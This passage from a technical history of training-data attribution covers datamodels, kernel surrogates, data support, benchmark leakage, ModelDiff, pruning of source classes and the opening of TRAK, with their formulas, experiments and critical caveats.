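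## 2022: datamodels predict a model's output from its training subset

Once the lab could train a small network in seconds, it could treat attribution as a prediction problem. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues pick one input, such as a test photograph, and train many networks on different random subsets of the training set. They then fit a simple function, called the input's datamodel, that predicts a network's output on that input from the list of training examples the network was given.

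A datamodel is a surrogate model, a simple function that imitates a complicated one. Earlier surrogates used to explain image classifiers usually imitated one trained network and described how its prediction changes when parts of the picture are missing. Leaving out a training example is straightforward, but leaving out a pixel is hard to define because the network must still receive some value in its place.

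### Definition and construction

Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and let $A$ be a learning algorithm. As before, $f_A(x;S')$ is the result of training on a subset $S'$ of $S$ and evaluating the trained model on an input $x$. A datamodel for $x$ is a function $g_\theta$ from subsets to numbers, whose parameters $\theta$ minimise the average error in predicting $f_A(x;S')$ over subsets sampled from a given probability distribution. Its only input is a list of $n$ ones and zeros that records which examples are in the subset, so it has no access to the pictures or their labels.

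Ilyas and colleagues estimate a datamodel in four steps:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of the training set.
2. Train a new network from scratch on each subset.
3. Run every network on $x$ and record its margin, which is the raw score (logit) of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.
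4. Fit a linear function of the ones and zeros to the recorded margins.

The linear function has a bias $\theta_0$ and one weight $\theta_j$ for each training example:

$$g_\theta(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[z_j\in S']$$

The fit is a least-squares regression with an added penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as L1 regularisation or the lasso:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(g_\theta(S_i)-f_A(x;S_i)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\theta_j|$$

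The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each image, the group tried 100 values of $\lambda$, chose the one that best predicted the margins of 50,000 networks left out of the fit, and then refitted using all the networks. If $x$ is a training image, the regression uses only the subsets that do not contain it.

Suppose there are four training examples with weights 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6, and the bias is −1.0. The predicted margin on the full set is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.9, so the network should classify $x$ correctly. Removing the first example lowers the margin to −0.3 and makes the prediction wrong. Removing the fourth, which pulls the network towards another class, raises the margin to 1.5. Removing either the second or the third leaves the prediction correct, with margins of 0.1 and 0.4, but removing both lowers the margin to −0.4 and makes the prediction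 wrong.

### Why the method uses margins, linear functions and a penalty

Whether the network classifies $x$ correctly is the most obvious output to predict, but it has two drawbacks. Over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly by all the trained networks or incorrectly by all of them, so these images gave no variation to learn from. Correctness also doesn't measure how close each network came to changing its answer.

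To choose among the alternatives, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same training subset and looked at how their outputs on each test image were distributed. Least squares works best when the random variation around the true value follows a normal distribution. A statistical test rejected normality on almost every image for correctness, the probability given to the correct class, and the loss. The results for the margin were consistent with normally distributed outputs. They call this test a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the regression to work.

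The lab had no theoretical reason to expect a linear function to be accurate, but it is convenient. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is the sum of their weights, so the 100 examples whose removal is predicted to lower the margin most are the ones with the 100 largest weights. Finding them doesn't require a search through possible sets.

The L1 penalty reflects the assumption that most training examples have no noticeable effect on any one prediction. It sets small weights to zero and shrinks the others.

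A datamodel applies to only one input, so CIFAR-10 needs 60,000 of them to cover its 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images. As with Feldman and Zhang's estimate, the same trained networks can be used for every input, so the computation needed for training, the most demanding step, hardly depends on the number of inputs. However, sharing networks means that the errors in different datamodels are correlated. A network that is unusually confident about one picture of a dog is likely to be confident about others, which affects all their regressions in the same direction.

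### Cost

Besides CIFAR-10, the group used Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images labelled by land use. Their version had 21,404 training images in 62 classes. They trained nearly four million networks in total.

| Fraction of training set (α) | CIFAR-10 networks | FMoW networks | Average CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | none | 71.6% |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 375,000 | 81.6% |
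| 0.5 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 89.6% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 91.8% |

The 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks at $\alpha = 0.5$ took 17 seconds each to train, or about 1,400 processor-hours in total. The 1.5 million networks at $\alpha = 0.1$ processed about as much data in total, because each trained on a fifth as many images.

The group could discard the networks, since the regression needs only the subsets and the margins. But the regression was also difficult because, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the table of ones and zeros has 300,000 rows and 50,000 columns and takes up about 60 gigabytes. Standard software ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. The group wrote a solver for graphics processors that fits the datamodels of all 10,000 test images at once.

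### Accuracy on new subsets

The group tested the datamodels on new random subsets of the same size. They trained 100 networks on each subset, averaged the networks' margins on every test image, and compared the averages with the datamodels' predictions. For CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the correlation was above 0.99.

This figure pools all the test images, which makes it look more impressive than it is. Some images are easy and have large margins whatever the training subset, and others are hard. Each datamodel's bias term can capture these differences without any information about individual training examples. Suppose the average margin varies between images with a standard deviation of 4, while the margin of a single image varies between subsets with a standard deviation of only 0.5. A predictor that always output each image's average margin would then reach a correlation of 0.99.

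Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three images separately and found a linear relationship within each. An appendix gives a stricter measure, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs for each test image, averaged over the test set. It was 0.32 with 100,000 networks. This figure understates how well datamodels predict average behaviour, because the actual outputs come from single networks and vary with the random seed.

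This variation between seeds sets a minimum prediction error for datamodels, as for any attribution method. If the seed moves an image's margin by a standard deviation of 1 and the choice of subset moves it by 0.3, the best possible prediction has a correlation of only 0.29 with the outputs of single networks. The group estimated the minimum error by training repeatedly on the same subsets. Training more networks brings a datamodel's error closer to this minimum.

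Noise also explains why the penalty matters. With no penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new subsets worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with the best $\lambda$. An unpenalised regression has to estimate 50,000 weights, and noise affects every estimate. When the subsets are random, the added error is roughly $n/(m-n)$ times the noise variance, or 50,000/250,000 = 0.2 here. In the example above, the noise variance is 1 and the subset accounts for a variance of only 0.09, so the added error would be more than twice the variance due to the subset. Predicting the image's average margin every time would be more accurate. A penalised regression can get close to that prediction by setting nearly all the weights to zero, then improve on it by using the examples that have a clear effect.

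### How the sampling fraction changes what a datamodel detects

A training example's effect depends on which other examples are in the subset, so its weight depends on $\alpha$. For instance, if most subsets contain many pictures similar to a photograph of an aeroplane against a blue sky, the networks will nearly always classify that photograph correctly. No single training picture will then seem to matter, though the group as a whole might be essential.

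Suppose a network recognises the photograph as long as it trained on at least one of ten near-identical pictures. Adding one of these pictures changes the result only when the other nine are absent. They are absent from about 0.2% of subsets at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the datamodel gives each picture almost no weight, but from about 39% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where each gets a substantial weight. In a real example from Ilyas and colleagues, the datamodel at $\alpha = 0.1$ gave its largest weights to near-duplicates of a test image, and the datamodel at $\alpha = 0.5$ missed them.

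Small subsets are worse for an unusual photograph that depends on a few particular training images. If a model needs two rare images together to classify the photograph correctly, only 1% of subsets contain both at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with about 56% at $\alpha = 0.75$. With small subsets, the margin also varies for many other reasons because so much of the training set is missing, and the regression tends to spread that variation over many examples. Datamodels at higher $\alpha$ had fewer nonzero weights, as one would expect if they pick up the effects of smaller groups of training images.

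The researchers checked this reasoning in a simulation where they could control the size of the groups. They generated 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, each present in 10% to 50% of the points. The model was a linear regression, which is so fast that they could fit datamodels to a million subsets. They then deleted all the points that shared a feature and compared the actual effect on predictions with the effect the datamodels predicted. The best value of $\alpha$ was higher for rare features than for common ones.

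There is therefore no single correct $\alpha$, and the group estimated datamodels at several values. Datamodels estimated at a low $\alpha$ also describe weaker networks, and conclusions about these may not hold for stronger ones. Networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of about 72%, compared with 93% for networks trained on all of it.

### The link to subsampled influence estimates

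Feldman and Zhang's estimate, which compares how often networks trained with and without an example are correct, also uses random subsets. The datamodels project began with 5,000 networks that Feldman and Zhang provided. Ilyas and colleagues prove a lemma about networks trained on random halves of the training set. An unpenalised linear regression predicts whether each network classifies $x$ correctly from the examples in its half. As the number of networks grows, the regression weights approach Feldman and Zhang's estimates, apart from a constant factor that depends on the numbers used to code presence and absence.

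This is because random sampling makes the presence of one example almost independent of the presence of any other. In a regression with independent inputs, the weight on each input is the difference between the average output when that input is present and the average output when it is absent.

With a finite number of networks, the two methods perform very differently. The group changed one component at a time and measured how well each version predicted the outputs of new networks. The last column gives a score for predicting whether a network is correct, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

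| Estimation method | Networks | Output used | Rank correlation | Score for predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| L1-penalised regression | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

Changing the output from correctness to margin helped most, even for predicting correctness. The penalised regression added a smaller but clear improvement. The comparison is slightly unfair to Feldman and Zhang, who wanted to find the training examples with the largest effects and did not need to predict the output for a whole subset.

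The same appendix relates datamodels to the Shapley value, which divides credit among training examples by averaging over subsets of every size. If each example is included independently with its own probability, the expected output is a smooth function of these probabilities. An example's datamodel weight is approximately the slope of this function with respect to that example's probability when every probability equals $\alpha$. Its Shapley value is the average of this slope as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. A datamodel with $\alpha = 0.5$ is thus a linear approximation around half-size training sets, and using it to predict results for the full set is an extrapolation.

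### Why a linear function might work

Training a deep network takes many steps on an irregular loss surface, and there is no obvious reason for the model's output to be a sum of separate contributions from its training examples. Duplicate examples make one another redundant, and some examples may be useful only in combination. Ilyas and colleagues admitted that they had "very little justification" for this additive assumption beyond its success, and listed it as an open question.

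Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, gave a partial answer later that year. They average the output over random seeds, so that it depends only on the subset, and include each example independently with probability $p$, which plays the role of $\alpha$. For $p = 0.5$, write $x_j = 1$ if example $j$ is present and $x_j = -1$ if it is absent. Any function of the subset, however complicated, then has an exact expansion

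$$f(x)=c_0+\sum_j c_j x_j+\sum_{j<k}c_{jk}\,x_jx_k+\dots$$

with further terms for groups of three or more examples. The term $c_{jk}x_jx_k$ represents an interaction, an effect of two examples together that their separate effects do not account for. For other values of $p$ the same expansion works after rescaling each $x_j$ to have mean 0 and variance 1.

These terms are all uncorrelated over random subsets, so the best linear approximation keeps the constant and the single-example terms unchanged and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the dropped terms. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that an example's datamodel weight equals the average effect of adding that example to a random subset, when the datamodel is fit without a penalty. This extends the lemma of Ilyas and colleagues from half-size subsets to any $p$.

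The simplest interaction involves two duplicates. Let the output be 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 if neither is. The expansion is

$$f=\tfrac34+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_1x_2$$

The linear approximation gives each duplicate a weight of 0.5. It predicts 0.25 when neither is present, 0.75 when one is and 1.25 when both are. Each prediction is off by 0.25, but the approximation correctly predicts a higher output with the duplicates than without them.

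A datamodel can thus be informative even when interactions exist, as long as they are small in total. Saunshi and colleagues argue that they should be small because networks trained on overlapping random subsets tend to behave alike. To make this precise, take a random subset $x$ and create a second subset $x'$ by keeping each example's status with probability $\rho$ and otherwise drawing it again. The noise stability of $f$ is

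$$\bar h(\rho)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

A term that involves $k$ examples contributes its squared coefficient multiplied by $\rho^k$ to the numerator, so interactions fade faster than single effects as the subsets become less alike. It follows that

$$\frac{\text{error of the best linear fit}}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}\le\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the noise stability is close to 1 for some small $\rho$, the linear fit must have a small error by this measure.

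They also found a way to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. Noise stability, before the division by $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]$, is a polynomial in $\rho$ whose coefficients are the total squared weights of the terms of each size. Fitting a curve to measurements at a few values of $\rho$ gives the share of squared weight that belongs to interactions. For an error of $\epsilon$, the number of training runs grows as $1/\epsilon^3$ and does not depend on the size of the training set, whereas ordinary regression may need a number proportional to $n/\epsilon^2$.

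Saunshi and colleagues applied the procedure to networks trained on random halves of a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated error was below a tenth of $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]$. The fit looked best for images that the networks got confidently right or wrong, and much worse for images with margins near zero.

This is weaker support for linearity than it seems, because $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]$ includes the square of the average margin. An image with an average margin of 5 and a variance of 1 between subsets would have a relative error of at most 1/26, even if all the variation came from interactions. In the duplicates example, the error is 1/12 of $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]$, which would count as a good fit, but it is a third of the variance a datamodel is meant to explain. The measure may also partly explain the poorer fit near zero margin, where the squared average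 adds almost nothing to the denominator.

Their explanation for the success of the margin is more convincing. Suppose a test image has 100 relevant training images, and the log-odds of the correct class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other classes) are 0.2 times the number present, minus 10. With all 100 present, the log-odds are 10 and the probability is 99.995%. Removing one relevant image lowers the probability by about 0.001 percentage points, but removing 60 lowers it to 12%, a far larger drop than the 0.06 points expected from multiplying the first effect by 60. The log-odds change linearly, falling by 0.2 for each image removed and by 12 for all 60. Saunshi and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. The margin in *Datamodels* compares the correct class with the most probable other class rather than all the others together, but it also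 keeps changing after the probability has levelled off near 1.

The example assumes that the log-odds are linear, so it shows that the margin can be linear but doesn't show that it is in real networks. A small average error on random subsets also doesn't guarantee good predictions about removing a chosen group. Saunshi and colleagues bound the error from neglected interactions, and their bound grows exponentially with the size of the group, doubling with every two examples removed when $p = 0.5$. In removal experiments on CIFAR-10, the predictions were far more accurate than this worst case.

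### Kernel surrogates

More recent work has found settings where linear surrogates clearly miss some effects. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, study how whole training tasks, or examples placed in a language model's prompt, affect performance. They replace the linear function with a kernel surrogate, which predicts the outcome for a new subset using a weighted sum over subsets whose outcomes are already available. Subsets that resemble the new one have more influence. The similarity of two subsets is $e^{-\gamma D}$, where $D$ is the number of items that appear in only one of them and $\gamma$ is a constant. Given enough data, this function can represent interactions of any kind.

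The kernel surrogate had a lower error than the linear one in all four areas tested. The error fell from 4.4 to 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 4.6 to 1.5 for small transformers that learn modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders), from 0.8 to 0.4 for prompt examples, and from 0.2 to 0.1 for simulated robot tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for prompts about coin flips and from 0.76 to 0.80 for the robot tasks. For modular addition it rose from 0.18 to 0.30, though the standard deviation between runs was 0.12.

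How well a linear surrogate fits also depends on the training method. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on another modular arithmetic task. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the curvature of the loss increased during training and the linear surrogate's score dropped to 0.01. With two methods that favour flatter regions of the loss surface, the score stayed fairly steady. The kernel surrogate fit well with all three methods.

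They also give conditions under which a linear surrogate is sufficient. If interactions and higher-order effects are small, its weights approximately equal influence functions, which are estimated from gradients and curvature. In a simple binary classification task, the effects of removing single training examples and retraining had a correlation of 0.98 with the linear surrogate's estimates and 0.97 with those from influence functions.

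These results make it hard to defend linearity as a general property of training, but they do not show that a kernel would improve the original datamodels. Zhang and colleagues mostly work with between ten and a few hundred items, whereas a CIFAR-10 datamodel has 50,000. If two random halves of those 50,000 examples are drawn, about 25,000 examples will be in exactly one of them, and this number varies by only about a hundred between pairs. The kernel would therefore give nearly all pairs of subsets about the same similarity score, which would provide little information for predicting the model's output.

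A kernel surrogate also has no single weight for each training example. Zhang and colleagues score an example by averaging the surrogate's predictions over many random subsets that contain it. Fitting a linear datamodel gives each example's weight directly, and adding up the weights of any group predicts the effect of removing that group.

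## 2022 to 2023: what datamodels revealed about models and datasets

Developers rarely train on a random half of their data, so accurate predictions for random subsets have little practical value in themselves. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used their datamodels to study which training images a prediction depends on and to look for test images that also appear in the training set. Follow-up papers used the same approach to compare training methods, choose training data and look for signs of tampering.

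### Data support and brittle predictions

The data support of an image is the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes retrained models misclassify that image on average, meaning that their mean margin is below zero. A prediction with a small data support is brittle because it depends on a few training images.

Finding the exact data support would require training on every possible subset. A linear datamodel narrows the search to one set of each size $k$, the images with the $k$ largest weights. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues searched as follows:

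1. Remove the $k$ training images with the largest weights, for $k$ = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280.
2. For each $k$, train 20 new networks on the remaining images and average their margins on the test image.
3. Interpolate between these averages to estimate the $k$ at which the margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to that number.

Suppose the average margin is 0.6 after removing 80 images and −0.2 after removing 160. A straight line between these points crosses zero at 140 images, and the final estimate is 20% higher, at 168.

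The extra 20% allows for noise in the measured margins. When the group removed only the interpolated number of images and retrained, the networks misclassified 67% of the test images on average, compared with 92% when it removed the extra 20% as well. For that 92%, the estimate is an upper bound, since the datamodel might have missed a smaller set.

The group ran this search on 300 CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class. For about half of them, removing a specific set of about 0.4% of the 50,000 training images was enough to reverse the prediction. The paper's introduction puts the number removed at fewer than 200, while its detailed results put it at 250 or fewer. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough.

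The percentage is small partly because it is a share of the whole training set. The images with the largest weights usually belong to the same class as the test image, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 200 images are about 4% of a class. Other ways of choosing which images to remove still did much worse. The group tried influence functions, distances between a network's internal activations, and TracIn, which multiplies the loss gradients of a training image and a test image at several points during training and adds up the results. The best of these needed more than 600 removals to reverse a fifth of the predictions.

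Mislabelling is even more effective than removal. For each test image, the group took the training images with the largest weights and relabelled them as the wrong class that networks already scored highest. Mislabelling 35 chosen images was enough to reverse half of the predictions. Mislabelling an image takes away evidence for the right answer, as removal does, but also adds evidence for a wrong one. A prediction supported by many training images can therefore still be vulnerable to label tampering.

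Like robust accuracy, data support describes a worst case. An attacker would need access to the training set and a good estimate of the weights, and accidentally losing a few hundred images is very unlikely to remove the ones a prediction depends on. The result shows that many correct predictions depend on a small part of the data, but it does not measure how often such predictions fail in use.

An estimate that takes less compute adds up an image's datamodel weights, from the largest down, until the sum exceeds the image's average margin. It needs no further training once the datamodel exists, and it correlated highly with the results of the full search. The lab later used TRAK to repeat the brittleness study with less compute.

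### Predicting the effect of removing chosen images

In the search for data support, Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels only to choose which images to remove, then measured the effect by retraining. They also tested whether datamodels could predict the size of the effect.

For each test image, the group retrained models without each of 30 sets of training images, chosen by five methods at six sizes from 10 to 1,280 images. Two methods chose the images with the largest or the most negative datamodel weights, and the other three chose the top images according to influence functions, TracIn and internal activations. The predicted drop in the margin was the sum of the removed images' datamodel weights. Across all test images and sets, its correlation with the measured drop was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images of FMoW.

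This is a harder test than predicting results for new random subsets. The group had fitted these datamodels to random subsets containing half of CIFAR-10 or three quarters of FMoW, but here used them to predict the effect of removing deliberately chosen examples from the full set. Three of the five methods for choosing those examples also did not use datamodels.

The correlations still somewhat overstate how well the predictions would do on a typical practical question. The largest sets had 128 times as many images as the smallest, and some removals were expected to lower the margin and others to raise it. It is easier to get a high correlation over such a wide range than to predict which of two similar sets matters more. The correlation was even higher within each selection method, but those comparisons also mixed sets of very different sizes.

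The group also looked for cases where the predictions would fail:

- When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the results were more scattered but still strongly correlated with the predictions.
- When they removed up to 2,560 images with weights of zero, the margin hardly changed. This was a useful check, because the L1 penalty could have hidden many small effects that added up to a large one.
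- When they removed images that influence functions or TracIn rated as harmful to the prediction, the correlation was lower. The real effects of these removals were also much smaller.
- When they retrained with a different network design, the datamodels still predicted the effects, but less accurately.

Datamodels fitted at other values of the sampling fraction $\alpha$ also gave strong correlations, but the best value depended on the kind of removal. All these comparisons used averages over repeated training runs, typically 20, and the predictions matched single runs less closely.

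### Test images that share a scene with training images

Large positive weights usually belong to training images that look like the test image and have the same label. Large negative weights often belong to similar-looking images from other classes. Sometimes the training image and the test image show the same object. This train-test leakage can inflate a benchmark score, because the network has in effect already seen the test image with its label.

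To estimate how common this is in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each test image next to ten candidate training images and asked them to select any that showed exactly the same object, such as the same car from another angle. Nine workers reviewed each test image. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers selected the same candidate. According to the main text, the candidates were the images with the ten largest weights, but according to an appendix, they were those with the five largest and the five most negative weights. Nearly all the matches were among the five with the largest weights.

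The true share could be higher or lower. Workers may have mistaken two similar cars for the same one, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and have no record of their source. But workers would also have missed any duplicate outside the ten candidates.

FMoW allows a more objective check because its images have geographic coordinates. The group counted a test image as leaked if a training image was taken within a chosen distance of it, then checked whether that training image had one of the ten largest weights. Datamodels consistently found more of these pairs than the standard method, which looks for training images with similar internal activations. About 20% of the FMoW test images were within a quarter of a mile of a training image, even though the dataset had already been searched for duplicates.

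Both studies found a fault in a benchmark that removing the duplicates would fix. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler had already used internal activations and manual inspection in 2020 to produce a version of CIFAR with fewer duplicates.

### Datamodel embeddings

The weights of a datamodel can also describe the image it was fitted to. Ilyas and colleagues call this list of weights a datamodel embedding. Two images have similar embeddings if networks rely on the same training images to classify them.

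The group clustered the embeddings within each class using a standard method, and the images in each cluster appeared to share visual features. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each direction, or component, is a weighted combination of training images.

People looking for a pattern in a group of pictures often find one, so the researchers tested several components by retraining without the training images that had the largest positive values in each. The average margin fell on the 100 test images that matched the component most closely, rose on the 100 at the opposite end, and barely changed over the whole test set. The removed images therefore helped with one kind of picture and hurt with another, a trade-off that overall test accuracy would not reveal.

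Ilyas and colleagues consider these embeddings richer than a network's internal activations. Ten components accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the activations, whereas 500 accounted for only about half of that in the datamodel embeddings. Some of this difference may come from noise in the estimated weights, which also spreads variation over many components.

### Comparing two learning algorithms

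A given position in a datamodel embedding refers to the same training image for every model, so researchers can compare embeddings from models that have nothing else in common. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses such comparisons to find out how changing the training method alters the features that models rely on.

Shah and colleagues looked for a change to the input that affects the predictions of models trained with one algorithm but not those trained with another. Adversarial perturbations could do this for almost any two algorithms, so they also required the change to involve a feature that occurs naturally in the data and is meaningful to people. Their method therefore doesn't look for non-robust features that people cannot see.

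ModelDiff first fits datamodels for both algorithms on the same training set and scales each list of weights to length 1. For each test image, it then removes from the first algorithm's weights $\theta^{(1)}$ the part that points in the same direction as the second algorithm's weights $\theta^{(2)}$:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)}=\theta^{(1)}-\big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

The remainder represents ways of relying on the training data that are specific to the first algorithm. PCA then finds the main patterns in these remainders across all the test images. For each pattern, a person looks at the test images that match it best, guesses what they have in common, and adds that feature to other images to see whether the two sets of models respond differently.

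One case study used Living17, a dataset with 17 kinds of animals, to examine data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. Augmentation raised test accuracy from about 81% to 89%. ModelDiff found a group of test images of spiders on webs, which suggested that the augmented models used the web to recognise the spider. The table gives the results of this test and five others. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to a label.

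| Training methods compared | Feature added | Label | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without augmentation | Spider web | Spider | +11% with, +1% without |
| With and without augmentation | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% with, +2% without |
| With and without pre-training on ImageNet | Yellow patch | Landbird | −4% with, +12% without |
| With and without pre-training on ImageNet | Human face | Landbird | +4% with, −1% without |
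| Low and high learning rate | Two rectangles | Truck | +7% low, +2% high |
| Low and high learning rate | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% low, +9% high |

(The batch size also differed in the learning-rate comparison. For the spider web, other passages of the paper give increases of 13% and 15% instead of 11%.)

The last step provides stronger evidence than suggestive pictures alone, because a wrong guess would have failed the test. The method still depends on someone noticing the right feature, and it can miss important differences. Some effects, such as the one for dogs, are also modest.

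The spider-web result resembles Madry's example of pen marks on X-rays. Augmentation improved the benchmark score but also made the models rely more on the background. Accuracy alone would not have shown this. Shah and colleagues found similar patterns with ModelDiff even when they used only test images on which the two algorithms made the same predictions. The method identifies these patterns but does not remove them. It requires datamodels for both algorithms, although it gave similar results with a tenth as many trained models.

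### Removing harmful source classes

In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tried to repair a model by changing its training data. In transfer learning, adding data to the original (source) dataset usually improves accuracy on the new (target) task, but some source data can lower that accuracy.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They chose classes instead of single images because they expected a whole class to have a more measurable effect on what the network learns. Removing one class at a time would miss the effect of redundant classes. For example, ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so removing one makes little difference.

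They trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the classes, and adapted them all to the target tasks. The influence of a class $C$ on a target image $t$ is the difference between two averages:

$$\text{Infl}[C\to t]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(t;S)\mid C\subset S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(t;S)\mid C\not\subset S\big]$$

Here $f(t;S)$ is the probability that a network trained on the source data $S$ assigns to the correct label. The estimate is of the same kind as Feldman and Zhang's and involves no regression. The group also tried fitting linear datamodels, which did marginally worse for whole classes. Penalised regression is much less necessary when estimating the effects of only 1,000 classes than of 50,000 images. For individual ImageNet images, datamodels gave cleaner results but required 71,828 networks.

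The most helpful source classes for CIFAR-10 were close relatives of its own classes, such as "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse". Harmful ones included "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle". The group then removed the most harmful classes, trained on the rest of ImageNet, and adapted only the last layer of the network to each target task. Some of the results, with standard deviations over ten runs, were as follows:

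| Target task | Accuracy with all of ImageNet | Accuracy without harmful classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16 ± 0.30% | 83.64 ± 0.40% |
| Pets | 83.41 ± 0.55% | 87.59 ± 0.24% |
| Aircraft | 36.08 ± 1.07% | 36.88 ± 0.74% |
| Flowers | 82.92 ± 0.52% | 82.89 ± 0.48% |

Average accuracy rose on ten of the eleven target tasks, but several of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The figures are also the best results over different numbers of removed classes, which slightly favours the method. The improvements on CIFAR-10 and Pets are too large for these effects to explain. Choosing source classes related to the target by hand gave only 75.53% on CIFAR-10, so the gain did not come simply from discarding irrelevant data.

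Repairing individual mistakes was less reliable. In one example, networks often mistook a CIFAR-10 dog for a horse, largely because of the "sorrel horse" class, according to the estimates. Without that class, the networks recognised the dog more often. The group then tested 26 target images, each paired with the source class that harmed its prediction most. Removing the class made correct predictions more frequent in 61.5% of cases and less frequent in 34.6%. In a broader set of 112 images, the figures were 53% and 34%. Removing a class also removes any useful information it contained, and that loss can outweigh the benefit.

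The repair also took a lot of computation. Each source network took about 30 minutes on one V100 graphics processor, so the full set took about 3,770 processor-hours. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023), which also studies how to prune source datasets, criticises this kind of selection as "prohibitively slow" because it takes far more computation than the transfer learning itself. It proposes a faster method that matches source classes to target classes. Jain and colleagues' estimates may be partly reusable, since they worked fairly well for a larger network, but estimates made for CIFAR-10 were much less useful for other target tasks.

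### Finding planted training images

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to some training images so that models learn to assign a chosen label to any image with the trigger. The trigger predicts the label just as any useful feature does, so it is hard to define what a defence should look for.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if training on images that contain it greatly changes the model's output for other images that contain it. Datamodels are well suited to measuring this because they estimate the joint effect of a group whose members have little effect individually. Suppose an attacker plants 500 images, and each has a weight of 0.02 in the datamodel of another image with the trigger. None of them would stand out in a ranking, but together they raise the margin by 10.

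The paper proves that, under a further assumption, datamodels approximate a feature's strength well. In its experiments, these estimates had a strong linear correlation with direct measurements on the planted images. But the assumption about the trigger did not always hold. In one case the trigger's strength was zero, so a search for the strongest feature would have had no basis for singling out the planted images.

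A developer can diagnose a poisoned dataset by flagging suspicious images, then try to repair it by deleting them and retraining the model. Both steps depend on the trigger being stronger than every natural feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, or an unpoisoned dataset contains a very strong feature, the search could lead the developer to delete legitimate images.

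## 2023: TRAK makes attribution affordable

Datamodels were accurate, but fitting them for CIFAR-10 took hundreds of thousands of training runs. Influence functions and other gradient methods took little computation but predicted poorly. In 2023, Park and colleagues published TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), aiming for a method that had both advantages. TRAK approximates a neural network with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The statistician Daryl Pregibon had worked out a good attribution formula for logistic regression in 1981.

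### The linear datamodeling score

The group first needed a common measure of accuracy to compare TRAK with other methods. Researchers often just looked at the training examples a method ranked highest, which is subjective. Some compared the scores with leave-one-out effects or Shapley values, which require too much computation for large models. Others used the scores for a separate task, such as finding mislabelled examples, but the results depended heavily on the details of that task.

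Park and colleagues instead measured how well the scores predict the results of training on different subsets. Almost all attribution methods are additive, meaning that they treat the importance of a group of examples as the sum of its members' scores. If $\tau(z)_i$ is the score of training example $z_i$ for a target $z$, the prediction for a subset $S'$ is therefore

$$g_\tau(z,S')=\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S'}\tau(z)_i$$

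The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between these predictions and the outputs of models actually trained on $m$ random subsets:

$$\text{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\big(\{f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\;\{g_\tau(z,S_j)\}_{j=1}^m\big)$$

Here $\theta^\star(S_j)$ is the parameters after training on $S_j$. The group drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training set, trained five models on each, and averaged the five outputs. They computed the correlation for each target, then averaged the correlations over all targets. These 500 models are needed only for the test and can be reused to evaluate any number of methods.

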